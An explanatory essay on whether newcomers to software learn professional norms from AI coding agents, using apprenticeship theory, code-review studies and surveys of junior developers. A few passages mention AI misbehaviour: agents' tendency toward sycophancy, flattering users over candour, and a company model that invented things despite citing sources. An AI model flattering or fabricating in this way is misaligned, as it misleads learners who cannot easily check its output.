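# What Newcomers to Software Learn from AI Coding Agents: Tone, Accountability, Working Habits and Skill

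## What is a coding agent, and what would it mean for one to be a mentor?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the source files that make up a program), edits those files, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Software developers widely adopted coding agents during 2025 and 2026. Junior developers, meaning people in their first year or two of paid work, now ask agents many of the questions they used to ask senior colleagues. Besides programming, conversations with seniors taught them how to talk about a colleague's mistake, when to admit their own, and how much to check their work before anyone else sees it. Newcomers to software, including students and first-time volunteers as well as paid juniors, may now be learning some of this from agents, or may not be learning it at all.

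*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that lets the model open files and run programs. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The wider term "AI assistant" also covers chatbots and code completion, which answer or suggest but do not act by themselves. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) points out that a programmer using those tools still has to act on the answer, whereas a programmer using an agent mostly approves or rejects work the system has already done. Newcomers can therefore learn from an agent by imitating its finished work, as well as from the kind of advice a chatbot gives.

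### How a change reaches a product

Developers keep a program's files in a repository, a shared store that preserves every earlier version. Professional teams generally do not let one person change the main copy alone. Work starts with a task, such as a report of a bug (a fault in the program), and a developer edits a separate copy of the files. The developer then runs the tests, which are small programs that give the product known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If the tests pass, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the main copy with a written description. In code review, someone other than the author examines the change and writes comments, and the author answers them and revises. Finally, somebody with the authority to do so merges the change, which makes it part of the main copy and eventually of the product that customers use. In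 open-source projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, this person is called a maintainer.

Agents now do something at every one of these steps. Given a task in ordinary language, an agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, a loop that Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, describe. It can then draft the pull request, and a second agent can comment on it. What developers want to keep for themselves is mostly the deciding. In August and September 2026 Ververs and colleagues asked 171 people who use coding agents at least monthly who should do each of 19 jobs, and six of those jobs follow the path of a change:

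| Job | Human, alone or mainly | About equally | Agent, alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Tracing how the existing code works | 7% | 23% | 70% |
| Writing the change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing the change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
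| Judging that it is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Most respondents worked in Germany and about half held senior roles, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the large gaps between rows. The division of work between developers and agents is also changing. Ververs and colleagues earlier studied what four prominent early adopters wrote about their working methods in 2025. Those four kept the job of splitting work into pieces small enough for a person to review, while the 2026 respondents share it with their agents.

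JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, the developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they had written 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from broad ranges.) Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only the agents that it can detect, so the true share may be higher. Pull requests also vary enormously in size, so the figure does not mean that agents wrote 40% of all code.

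### Norms and skills

A professional norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how members of an occupation should behave. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of. For example, every developer on a team might agree that reviewers should read every line, yet on Friday afternoons most of them might skim and press "approve". A newcomer to that team will read every line or skim depending on whether she goes by what her colleagues tell her or what she sees them do.

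The same distinction affects how to read the two surveys. JetBrains asked developers about code they had already produced, so its survey measures conduct, as they remember it. Ververs and colleagues asked who *should* do each job, which is closer to a question about approval, although they present the answers as a description of how developers divide the work. A developer can sincerely believe that a human must make the final judgment and still merge code they have barely opened. Relying on an agent's code without inspecting it line by line, and judging it by how the program behaves, is called "vibe coding". The table doesn't show how many of the 86% do this when a deadline is close.

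Norms also differ from skills. Writing a test takes skill, because a developer has to pick inputs that would expose a fault and work out the right answer for each. A norm is what makes the developer feel obliged to write the test even when the fix looks trivial and no one would notice the omission. Plenty of capable programmers skip tests, and a conscientious beginner may write tests that check nothing useful. With a coding agent, a pull request can include tests even if its human author has neither the skill nor the sense of obligation. A researcher who counted the tests in that repository would see good practice but couldn't tell whether the newcomer had learned either.

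The idea that agents teach norms therefore has to be split into three claims. The first is that agents behave in a certain way, for example by writing tests or describing faults politely. The second is that people who work with agents adopt that behaviour, and the third is that they keep it up once the agent is gone. Records of agents' pull requests provide evidence only about the first claim. Testing the second requires looking at what people write and do themselves, and testing the third requires taking the agent away and looking again.

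### What a mentor does

A mentor shows a newcomer how the work is done, explains why, corrects mistakes, vouches for the newcomer, and introduces them to people worth knowing. A de facto mentor is a person or system that newcomers learn from in daily work although nobody appointed it to teach. Agents are at least present for long enough to play that part. Few juniors get an hour a day of a senior's attention, but in the *Developer Survey 2026* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 80% of respondents used AI for at least that long each day.

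Agents mentor most naturally by showing how they work. A newcomer can watch which files an agent opens, what it runs before it edits anything, and how it describes its changes. Some of this resembles tacit knowledge, which practitioners use but find hard to put into words, such as where to look first when a program fails. But an agent can demonstrate only the work done at the keyboard. The job also includes telling a product manager that a deadline is impossible, and a junior can see how that is done only by being in the meeting.

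Agents explain patiently, at any hour, and as often as a newcomer asks, but their explanations are limited by what they can read. If a team chose a strange design because of a customer's complaint four years ago, and nobody recorded it, an agent can only guess at the reason. Feng and colleagues studied ten juniors and ten seniors and found that the juniors valued AI for basic questions but still relied on discussion with people for a deeper understanding of context. Twenty people is a small sample, and agents would be able to explain more of the context if teams recorded their reasons more carefully.

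Similarly, an agent can correct a newcomer's code more easily than their conduct. It can find a fault in the code and fix it, often before anyone else has seen it. A senior developer may notice that a junior has submitted code without reading it, and may say so even though the conversation will be unpleasant. An agent sees only part of what the newcomer does, and it may also be prone to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or candour.

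Agents cannot vouch for anyone. When a senior developer tells a manager that a junior is ready to run a release, the manager listens because the senior's own reputation is at stake. An agent can generate the same sentence, but it has no reputation on the team to lose and no performance review coming up. Developers do not regard it as answerable either. Nearly all of Ververs and colleagues' respondents, including those who do not use agents, agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Accountability is the expectation that people explain and justify their work and bear the consequences if it fails. An agent can state the rule that a developer should own a mistake, but it cannot set much of an example because it has nothing at risk.

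An agent is only slightly better at making introductions. It can work out from a repository's history who last changed a file and suggest that the newcomer ask that person, but it has no relationship with that person that would make them more willing to help. This matters a good deal in theories of apprenticeship, which hold that newcomers learn by doing real but low-risk work at the edge of a group (legitimate peripheral participation), and that the group's members let them in.

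None of this settles how much influence an agent has on the person using it. Ververs and colleagues also asked about pair programming, in which two developers work on one problem together. They asked how well respondents and a human partner had ever come to understand each other, and how well respondents and an agent had. About as many reported a better understanding with the agent as with the human. Those who had reached a better understanding with a human had more pair programming experience on average, and newcomers have very little. In the Stack Overflow survey, the most common answer about trust, given by 48% of those who answered, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which beginners are least able to do.

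### A first bug, fixed twice

In an invented example, Jonah has just joined a company that runs a ferry-booking website. His first task is to fix a bug in the calendar, which never offers the 31st of any month. The cause is a loop that stops one day early.

In one version he works beside Marit, a senior colleague. Jonah finds the line and asks who wrote this rubbish. Marit answers that the loop stops a day early, and that she approved it herself two years ago. Before he touches the line, she has him write a test that fails on the 31st, so that they will know when the fix works. Because she helped with the change, she asks Piotr, who looks after the booking pages, to review it instead. Piotr leaves two comments, Jonah answers them, and Piotr merges the fix. Two days later the monthly sales report is wrong, because someone had adjusted it long ago to make up for the missing day. Marit tells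 Jonah to post in the team's channel that his change caused the problem and that he is working on it. She adds underneath that she missed it too.

In the other version Jonah gives the bug report to an agent. Within minutes it finds the loop, calls the fault an "off-by-one error", corrects it, adds a test, runs all the tests and drafts a pull request. Jonah reads the summary and submits it. Piotr leaves the same two comments. Jonah passes them to the agent, which revises the code and drafts a polite reply to each. Piotr merges the fix, and two days later the sales report is wrong. Jonah asks the agent about it, and the agent traces the cause and prepares a second fix before lunch.

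The product ends up the same. The moments at which a norm could have passed to Jonah are these:

- *How someone describes the fault.* Marit and the agent both talk about the code and leave its author out of it, so Jonah could pick up the wording from either. Only Marit answers his remark about rubbish with an admission of her own.
- *When the test appears.* Marit makes him write it first and tells him why. The agent supplies one, and Jonah learns that fixes come with tests if he happens to open the file.
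- *What a question costs.* Marit has her own work to do, and from her face Jonah can judge how long he should try alone before he interrupts someone. The agent gives him no occasion to learn this.
- *Who checks the fix.* Marit steps aside because she helped to make it. With the agent, the message that all tests pass can look like a check that somebody has already done, and Piotr's comments become something to forward.
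- *Who hears about it when it breaks.* Marit sends Jonah to the whole team. In the agent's version he may well post the same message, but nothing in the session requires it, and he could submit the second fix as though it were an unrelated task.

Marit is a good mentor in this example, but another senior might have joined in the mockery, skipped the test and let Jonah take the blame alone. Jonah would have learned those norms just as readily. An agent can also do better than this one did. Teams increasingly keep an agent instruction file in the repository, often named AGENTS.md, and it could require the agent to ask Jonah for a failing test before editing anything. Marit probably uses an agent too. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors, so a newcomer who watches a senior at work in late 2026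 is often watching someone direct an agent.

Piotr appears in both versions, and in the second he is the only human who tells Jonah anything about his work. Code review has long spread knowledge through teams as well as caught faults, and agents are putting it under strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra comments could mean that reviewers are teaching more, but they could equally mean that Jonah is just passing Piotr's comments to his agent.

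## How do newcomers pick up professional norms from the people they work with?

Marit never set out to teach Jonah how developers talk about old mistakes. If he learned it from her, he did so while fixing a calendar. The best-known theory of this kind of learning comes from *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger. They argued that people learn a craft mainly by taking part in it alongside those who already practise it, and that getting better at the craft and becoming a member of the group are the same process.

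In legitimate peripheral participation, a newcomer has an accepted place in the group and watches others do the work that is still too difficult for them. A community of practice is a group that shares a craft and renews itself by bringing in newcomers this way.

### Five apprenticeships

The book is based on five cases from Lave's own fieldwork and other people's. *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, by Artyom, reproduces them at length. In Yucatán, a girl who becomes a midwife usually has a mother or grandmother who is one. As a child she sits in the corner during prenatal massages and hears stories about difficult births. Later she carries messages and fetches supplies, and after having a child of her own she may help at a birth. Along the way she learns that a midwife goes out at any hour of the night, though nobody states this to her as a rule. She rarely asks questions, and the older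 woman thinks of the arrangement mainly as help with the work.

The Vai and Gola tailors of West Africa had a more formal apprenticeship, which lasted about five years in shops where several masters worked in plain view. An apprentice learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order, starting with sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. This order kept serious failures rare, because a crooked button is easier to redo than a badly cut trouser leg. It also meant that he knew what the cutting was for before he learned to do it.

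Quartermasters in the US Navy plot their ship's position, and six of them do it together when the ship enters harbour. A novice starts by measuring depth or taking bearings on landmarks, then moves from job to job in the order that the information travels to the chart. Whoever plots the position has therefore done the jobs that supply the numbers, which helps the team catch errors. Novices could follow this work because the team had to do much of it by talking to each other. Hutchins, who studied the ship, noted that standing near people at work is not always enough to learn from them, and that onlookers can follow the use of some tools but not others.

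Newcomers to Alcoholics Anonymous learn to tell the story of their own drinking with almost no instruction. They listen to experienced members, who seldom correct a newcomer speaking at a discussion meeting unless he contradicts the group's beliefs. Instead, the next speakers pick up the parts of his story that fit, add similar episodes of their own and ignore the rest. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a norm passing from one person to another.

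Lave and Wenger give supermarket butchers as an example of apprenticeship failing. A union trade school taught the apprentices to make wholesale cuts that shops no longer used and to sharpen knives, which a company now delivered already sharpened. In the shop, managers earned most when skilled cutters cut meat and apprentices did work they already knew, usually running the wrapping machine. An apprentice who wrapped well stayed there until another apprentice arrived, sometimes for years. In some shops the machine was where he couldn't see anyone cutting meat. When a district manager told one apprentice to take some badly arranged trays back to the cutters, he said, "I'm scared to go in the back room."

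This apprentice had a job, a wage and real meat to handle, so real work by itself does not guarantee learning. But we can't tell from the butchers' case how much the layout mattered, because the schooling was poor and the managers had no reason to train anyone, and either could have prevented learning on its own. Apprentices got more practice at cutting in poor neighbourhoods, where a spoiled cut cost less, which suggests the price of a mistake mattered too.

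### Making thought visible, and bringing in recruits

Most of what a programmer does when she looks for a fault is invisible. A tailor's apprentice can see a hem, but a colleague watching the programmer's screen would see her open files and scroll. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article published by the AFT, an American teachers' union, points out that the same difficulty arises in schools, since a child can watch a parent plant and harvest crops but cannot watch anyone understand a paragraph.

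Collins, Brown and Newman (1987), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, proposed a way of teaching reading, writing and mathematics that would make expert thinking visible. *Cognitive Apprenticeship (Collins et al.)*, from Learning Theories, lists its six methods, all of which carry over to programming. In modelling, a senior developer talks through her search for a bug, including the guesses she drops. In coaching, she watches the junior try and offers hints. In scaffolding, she does the parts he can't manage yet, then gradually does less until he handles the whole task, which teachers call fading. In articulation, the junior explains his reasoning, and in reflection, he compares it with hers. In exploration, he chooses the problems himself.

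Teaching this way takes a lot of an expert's time. *Cognitive Apprenticeship & Instructional Technology*, by one of the model's creators, argued decades before coding agents existed that computers could make such teaching practical again. The paper was about teaching people how to think through a problem, and it left open whether a machine could also pass on a group's norms.

Employers have their own ways of conveying those expectations. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) described how organisations turn recruits into members, and later researchers sort the methods along six dimensions. The examples below apply these dimensions to a software company.

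| Dimension | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | New hires train together as a group | Each new hire joins a team alone |
| Formal or informal | Recruits spend weeks apart from working teams | Recruits start on real tasks at once |
| Sequential or random | The steps come in a known order | Tasks come as they turn up |
| Fixed or variable | Everyone knows when the training period ends | The team decides when somebody is ready |
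| Serial or disjunctive | Someone who has done the job shows the recruit how | The recruit has no predecessor to learn from |
| Investiture or divestiture | The company values recruits as they are | The company tries to remake them |

In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks followed business school graduates through their first ten months in new jobs. Those whose employers used a more institutionalised approach (roughly the left-hand column) reported less stress, less confusion about their role and more commitment to the organisation. They also reported fewer attempts to change how the job was done, and graduates with a more individual start rated their own performance higher. An institutionalised approach may therefore make people comfortable with existing norms without improving them. These findings are all based on self-reports. *Organizational Socialization*, a guide from QIC-WD,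 an American centre that works on child-welfare staffing, also warns that research so far gives no evidence that such methods directly cause newcomers to adjust.

A junior who learns mostly from an agent is close to the right-hand column, because he learns alone, on real tasks, in whatever order they arrive. The fifth row is harder to fill in, because an agent can show him how to do the job but has never been a junior at that company.

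### Newcomers to the Python project

Open-source projects are a good place to study these processes because people there communicate mostly in writing and keep all of it. Ducheneaut (2005), in *Socialization in an Open Source Software Community*, read a year of messages on the developers' mailing list of Python, a widely used programming language, and matched them to changes in its code. During 2002, 284 people wrote to the list, 136 of them only once. Only 28 people changed the code directly, and four of those made more than half of the changes. Only four people began writing code for the project after having written none in the previous two years.

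Ducheneaut followed one of the four, whom he calls Fred. In January Fred asked why a new version of Python had broken one of his programs. He then reported faults, usually with a few lines of code that would fix them, and the project gave him permission to change the code himself. In February he proposed adding his own module, a self-contained piece of software, to Python's standard collection. Guido van Rossum, who created the language, answered that he had no immediate objection but Fred would have to explain why his module was better than the alternatives. Fred ran a separate mailing list on the question for months while he kept fixing related faults, and eventually got his module in.

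A participant Ducheneaut calls David tried the same thing much faster. He reported one fault, without a fix, and a week later offered a module. The core members treated him with contempt, and after a couple more reports he left for good. Another participant, Jeff, knew the language very well and gave good advice, but he never wrote code for the project and never became a developer.

Ducheneaut used such cases to describe a typical route of six steps: watch the list, report faults with fixes, get permission to make changes, take on a module, defend it in public, and see it accepted. This looks a lot like the tailors' route from buttons to cutting, but he found no sign that anyone coached Fred or the others. They were already experienced programmers when they came, but they had to learn how to take part. According to the project's website, newcomers would have to learn whom to ask, how to persuade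 and how to take criticism. They mostly had to learn this on their own.

Python in 2002 was a single, mature project, and four successes are very few from which to infer a typical route. People like Fred might have succeeded whatever route they took. Still, the contrast between Fred and David helps separate norms from skills, because both could write a module and David's proposal failed before anyone had discussed his code much.

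### What code review teaches

Inside companies, developers correct each other most regularly in code review. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied the practice at Microsoft in 2012. The two researchers watched and interviewed 17 people as they reviewed code, classified 570 comments from past reviews, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

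All but one of the 17 said, unprompted, that they reviewed partly to learn or to teach. In the survey, however, only 8% of programmers ranked knowledge transfer as their main reason for reviewing, while 44% put finding defects first. The comments didn't match either motive very well. About 14% concerned defects, most of them small, and 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code. The researchers counted only 12 of the 570 comments, about 2%, as knowledge transfer, which meant pointing the author to documentation or some other resource.

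That count is surely too low for the question of norms. Most of the programmers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that at least one reviewer checks whether a change follows the team's conventions. A newcomer can learn what the team cares about from a comment on an unclear name, even if the comment doesn't link to anything. People can also learn simply from having reviews take place. A developer with more than 30 years in the industry recalled that people used to be very reluctant to let others criticise their code, but became less protective once review was normal. But recorded comments show only that someone offered a correction. Bacchelli and Bird acknowledged that they had no "hard evidence" that learning occurred, only people's word.

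### Sitting near teammates

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) come closer to hard evidence in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*. They studied software engineers at a large American online retailer, where every important change needed a colleague's review. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, often because a new member had joined when no desk near the team was free. This difference stopped mattering when the offices closed in 2020.

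While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 1.92 more review comments per program (one distinct change to the code) than engineers on split teams, an advantage of 23.9%. When everyone worked from home, the advantage shrank to 0.57 comments, or 7.1%. The researchers used this drop of 16.8 percentage points to estimate the effect of losing proximity. When they also accounted for fixed differences between individual engineers, the estimate was 18.3%, or 1.47 comments per program.

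This method works only if feedback on both types of team would have changed in parallel without the closures, as it had before them. Comments from people outside the team provide a further check. The closures did not change how far away those people sat relative to each group, and the researchers found no effect on their comments.

Engineers could have written these online comments from home, but sitting near teammates seems to have made them readier to ask questions. While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams asked 48.4% more follow-up questions than those on teams split between two buildings, and follow-up exchanges made up about half of the effect. Teams moved their daily meeting online if anyone could not attend in person, so two engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate worked in the other building.

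New and young engineers lost the most feedback, as did women, who lost 3.71 comments per program compared with 1.01 for men. Without their teammates nearby, women received comments from 14.7% fewer people per program, while the number of people reviewing men's work hardly changed. The extra feedback that women received in person came from women as well as men and included fewer rude comments, so more men lecturing them does not explain it.

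Comments only give engineers an opportunity to learn. The evidence that they did learn comes mostly from 2022 onwards, when the retailer called people back to the office. After it began requiring three days a week there, engineers whose whole team was local became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to introduce a serious bug, where the average was 3.5% of programs. They were also less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months. Engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together also continued to write better code after everyone was remote and feedback had evened out. The third claim about agents would require this sort of persistence. But code quality depends on both skill and norms, and the researchers did not measure how engineers treated each other's mistakes or admitted their own.

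Mentoring reduced experienced engineers' own output. They gave the most feedback, and they wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. The difference disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened. The retailer offered no explicit reward for detailed comments, because engineers could too easily have earned it with superficial ones. Mentoring was itself a norm there, sustained by managers' expectations and a shared sense that people should help when asked.

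### Power, schooling and bad habits

One objection to Lave and Wenger is that they make joining a group sound friendlier than it is. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic works about organisations, points out in *With special guest Davide Nicolini* that the learning they describe needs a gap in standing between experienced and inexperienced people, and that this gap can itself block learning. Ducheneaut presents the Python project as openly political. Fred succeeded partly because he had won over important members before he needed them, and the newcomers around him competed for those members' attention.

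Lave and Wenger were aware of this, and their book mentions steelworkers who hazed apprentices so roughly that they learned less, and employers who used apprentices as cheap labour. They describe well the route that accepted newcomers take, but explain much less well who gets accepted. Of 56 people who started writing to the Python list in 2002 and never contributed code, 50 wrote no more than eight messages. Some may have wanted only an answer to a question. Others may have met the same reception as David, and a theory built around participation explains little about people who never got to participate.

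Lave and Wenger's theory has more trouble with formal teaching. They chose examples in which schools do badly, and the butchers' school was terrible. But nobody learns to program just by watching a parent do it, and the Python newcomers must have acquired the skills they arrived with somewhere. Lave and Wenger could answer that they never proposed a method of teaching. In the passages that New Learning Online quotes in *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, they call legitimate peripheral participation a way of understanding learning and separate learning from deliberate instruction. This answers the charge that they recommended abolishing lessons, but it also means that employers can't use their theory to decide how much to teach. The theory seems on firmer ground for norms than for skills, because a course can tell Jonah to be gracious about other people's code, but he will find out at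 work whether his colleagues are.

The objection that matters most in practice is that groups pass on bad norms by the same means as good ones. When members of Alcoholics Anonymous take up one part of a newcomer's story and ignore another, they could be reinforcing any norm, good or bad. At Microsoft, a senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that he had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems. A junior developer who received such reviews would learn that reviewing means checking the formatting, and would later review other people's code that way.

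I think the theory still holds despite this objection, because it explains how people pass on norms, not which norms they pass on. But the objection does mean we can't assume that agents must fall short of past apprenticeships. An agent does not haze anyone, and it would not have answered David with contempt.

### What has to be in place, and what changes with an agent

Together, the cases suggest that newcomers need four things to take up a group's norms: real work, a chance to watch experts work, recognition as members, and correction they have a reason to care about. No single study tests all four, and the predictions below are inferences from the theory.

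Newcomers need real tasks that they can get wrong without much harm, like the tailors' buttons and Fred's small bugs. Agents now do many of these tasks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that both established and occasional open-source contributors mostly give agents routine jobs such as documentation and testing, and rarely performance tuning. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea, and concluded that work which once went to juniors now goes to seniors working with AI. None of the students or graduates had started work, so only the seniors could describe this from inside a company. If work has shifted this way, the theory predicts that newcomers will miss out on learning norms as well as on practice, much as surgical trainees got less to do when robots let surgeons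 operate with less help.

The prediction is less pessimistic if the newcomer is the one using the agent. Checking and finishing a change that an agent has drafted is a bit like sewing buttons on a garment that a master has cut. It shows the newcomer what a complete piece of work looks like, and it is useful if she later moves towards drafting changes herself. Otherwise she may be kept at the same task, as the butchers' apprentices were, because a manager has an obvious reason to leave a junior approving an agent's changes if she is good at it. The agent's help won't fade by itself either, since an agent normally gives as much help on the hundredth request as on the first unless somebody has set it up differently.

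An agent can be easier to watch than a senior colleague, because a newcomer can read the record of its work at her own pace. The theory predicts that she will pick up only the habits that appear in that record, such as searching the code before editing it.

But agents may also hide human experts' work from newcomers. Jonah can listen when Marit and Piotr work through a fault together, but if each of them works through it with an agent, the false starts and rejected suggestions stay in a private session and Jonah sees only the finished pull request. Hutchins's remark about tools applies here, since sharing the sessions would let onlookers see this work. Juniors on a team that doesn't share them are in the same position as the apprentices at the wrapping machine, who couldn't see the cutters.

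Agents are least able to give newcomers recognition. The midwife's granddaughter starts to pay closer attention once she wants to be a midwife. Nobody wants to become a coding agent, and an agent cannot admit anyone to a team, so the theory predicts that newcomers will copy its methods when these are useful but feel little pull to adopt its manners. Agents could also make it harder to earn recognition from people. Fred's fixes won trust because they took effort and showed that he understood the code. When an agent can produce a similar fix in minutes, a maintainer learns less about the person who sends it. A newcomer can also now do roughly what David did and turn up with a well-written module in her first week.

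Finally, correction has to come from someone whose opinion has consequences for the learner. Van Rossum could have kept Fred's module out of Python, so Fred spent months answering him. An agent's correction, whatever its tone, is private, and the newcomer loses nothing by ignoring it. The theory therefore predicts that she will accept the corrected code and keep the habit that produced the fault. But the proximity study showed that people who find it awkward to ask a colleague ask less, and that the young, the new and women lost most when asking became harder. Asking an agent has no social consequences, so they may get many more corrections than they would ever have sought from Piotr. Each would matter less to them, and we can't work out from the theory whether they would learn more from many such corrections or from a few of Piotr's.

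## When do junior developers ask an agent instead of a colleague?

Junior developers mostly ask an agent when the answer requires little knowledge of their company, or when the colleague who could answer is busy or makes them feel foolish for asking. Sometimes the colleague tells them to ask the agent. They still ask people why a team did something. The most detailed evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who asked juniors about their habits and also gave them a task to do with an agent.

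### Ten juniors and three bugs

In the summer of 2025 the researchers asked five senior developers to break tasks from their own work into steps and point out the judgments that beginners tend to miss. The seniors then rated the tasks, and the researchers built an exercise from the highest-rated one. The exercise was an administrative web application with three separate bugs that froze without showing an error message.

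Ten juniors had 30 minutes to repair it with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They were 22 to 24 years old, worked in the United States and had at most a year of full-time experience. They could let the agent edit the files or restrict it to answering questions about them. Afterwards each junior wrote an account of the fault, completed a survey and gave an interview. In the last phase, five other seniors each read two juniors' code, accounts and prompts without knowing who had written them.

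Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. The junior who fixed none had little experience of the programming language, mostly asked the agent about concepts, and said afterwards that it would have been better to let the agent do more. But the junior who fixed only one had let it do a great deal, and compared working with agents to "free-falling". This junior was one of three who told the agent to fix the problem straight away. Of the other two, one already knew the framework and finished in 15 minutes, and the other stopped after seven minutes with one bug left. With so few people, these results can't show which way of using an agent works best.

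The juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI, which they rated on a five-point scale, fell from 3.90 before the task to 3.30 after it. Six of the ten lowered their rating, including all three who had started at 5 and so could not have raised it. No comparison group did the task without an agent, so the drop may have come from using one or from spending half an hour on a hard problem in unfamiliar code. The lower ratings could also be more accurate. Half of the juniors rated their understanding of the application at 2 out of 5, and nobody chose 5.

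If agents do lower juniors' confidence, juniors may come to rely on them more. One junior said they always ask AI before starting to debug, and had noticed this dependence when the tool stopped working one day. Another could not judge the effect because they had never worked as a developer without AI.

### Which questions go where

Employers influence whether juniors ask an agent or a colleague. In Feng and colleagues' study, 16 of the 20 participants said their company encouraged using AI, and two of the juniors had to use particular tools regularly. Some seniors worked at companies that did not allow agents.

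Juniors asked AI basic questions when they had the choice, such as how to find something in a file or what a function does. One who worked for an investment company used it to learn the finance that a computing degree hadn't covered. Another compared it to talking to "a smart person that knows everything" and admitted to messaging teammates less.

The junior developers went to colleagues for reasons and history. One said that AI cannot explain a decision if the reason for it exists only in someone's head. Another thought that whoever wrote a piece of code could explain it better and faster. A third had tried a model trained on the company's sparse documentation and found that it cited its sources well but still invented things.

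Developers in general divide their questions between AI and colleagues in much the same way. Salomon, Koshchenko and colleagues studied this in *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2026), summarised in the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?* They followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 working days, collecting 834 short responses during and at the end of the day, and then surveyed 131 others. In the survey, 71% turned to AI to find out how to implement an algorithm and 60% to break down a task. They turned to colleagues to clarify requirements or business logic (65%) and to learn how someone had done something before (50%).

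This division works well for developers who can tell which kind of question they have, but newcomers often can't. One of Feng and colleagues' seniors described an AI tool that proposed a setup for a machine-learning project. The code ran, but the company could not accept it because it clashed with the tool versions everyone there used. The question had looked purely technical. A junior who doesn't know that the company has its own conventions has no reason to ask a colleague about them, and seeing the code run gives them no reason either. Several of the seniors worried that AI can confidently lead a junior to a solution that nobody on the team wants.

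### When a colleague says "ask the AI"

One junior in the study recalled that an engineer who had been mentoring them said, when the mentoring ended, that any further questions could go to GPT. The junior concluded that the engineer "trusts ChatGPT to teach me the same way that he would". The engineer may have meant only that he was busy, or that the remaining questions were simple. But his remark also suggested that a senior doesn't have to answer a newcomer's questions if GPT can, and the junior may one day tell someone else the same thing.

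For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Many said that Claude, the company's AI model, was now the first place they took questions they had once taken to colleagues. One, who enjoyed working with people in person, disliked that the common response to a question was "have you asked Claude?"

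Another employee reported asking far more questions than before, with 80–90% of them going to Claude. Colleagues would get as many questions from this person as before only if the total had grown five- to tenfold. A third employee said that Claude had reduced their dependence on the team by 80%, and that the remaining 20% was crucial and still required talking to people.

About half of those interviewed said their collaboration with colleagues had not changed. One senior engineer found it sad that juniors came to them with questions less often, but added that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. This was the engineer's impression, and Anthropic did not test it. Anthropic also sells Claude, and it interviewed the first employees who volunteered, whose answers were not anonymous. It acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. This makes employees' regrets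 more credible, since they had little reason to exaggerate them.

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues, 2025) found that students often pointed classmates who asked for help to generative AI instead of helping them. Students also reported feeling more isolated and less motivated as the support they relied on broke down. *An Exploration of How Generative AI Affects Workflow and Collaboration* (Salomon, Chin and colleagues, 2025) found that students on a software engineering course often went to AI before consulting their teammates, which reduced direct collaboration.

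A student who wants to ask classmates can therefore lose the chance because the classmates have changed their habits. The same could happen to a junior on a team where everyone else asks an agent first. Juniors don't fully control how much contact they have with colleagues, so telling them to ask people more often won't help much if those people refer them to the agent.

Junior developers who took such courses may also have less practice asking for and giving help. This is a guess, because the studies of students don't follow them into work.

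### An agent that does not judge

Many juniors never had a colleague like Marit, so it is fairer to compare an agent with the help they would really have received, which may have been a short answer three hours later or none at all. One junior in Feng and colleagues' study said that the seniors were mostly too busy to review code thoroughly. During an earlier internship, a mentor had told the same junior that the internet had an answer for everything, which the junior took to mean "why are you asking me so many questions?" One of the seniors, who had once been criticised for bothering senior engineers too much, said that AI had since taken over much of the work of answering such questions.

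Embarrassment matters to experienced developers as well. In the survey for *From Disruptions to Discussions*, 62% of respondents said AI was easier to ask because they did not have to fear embarrassment. An Anthropic employee was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time. This relief may matter most to people like the young engineers and women in the proximity study.

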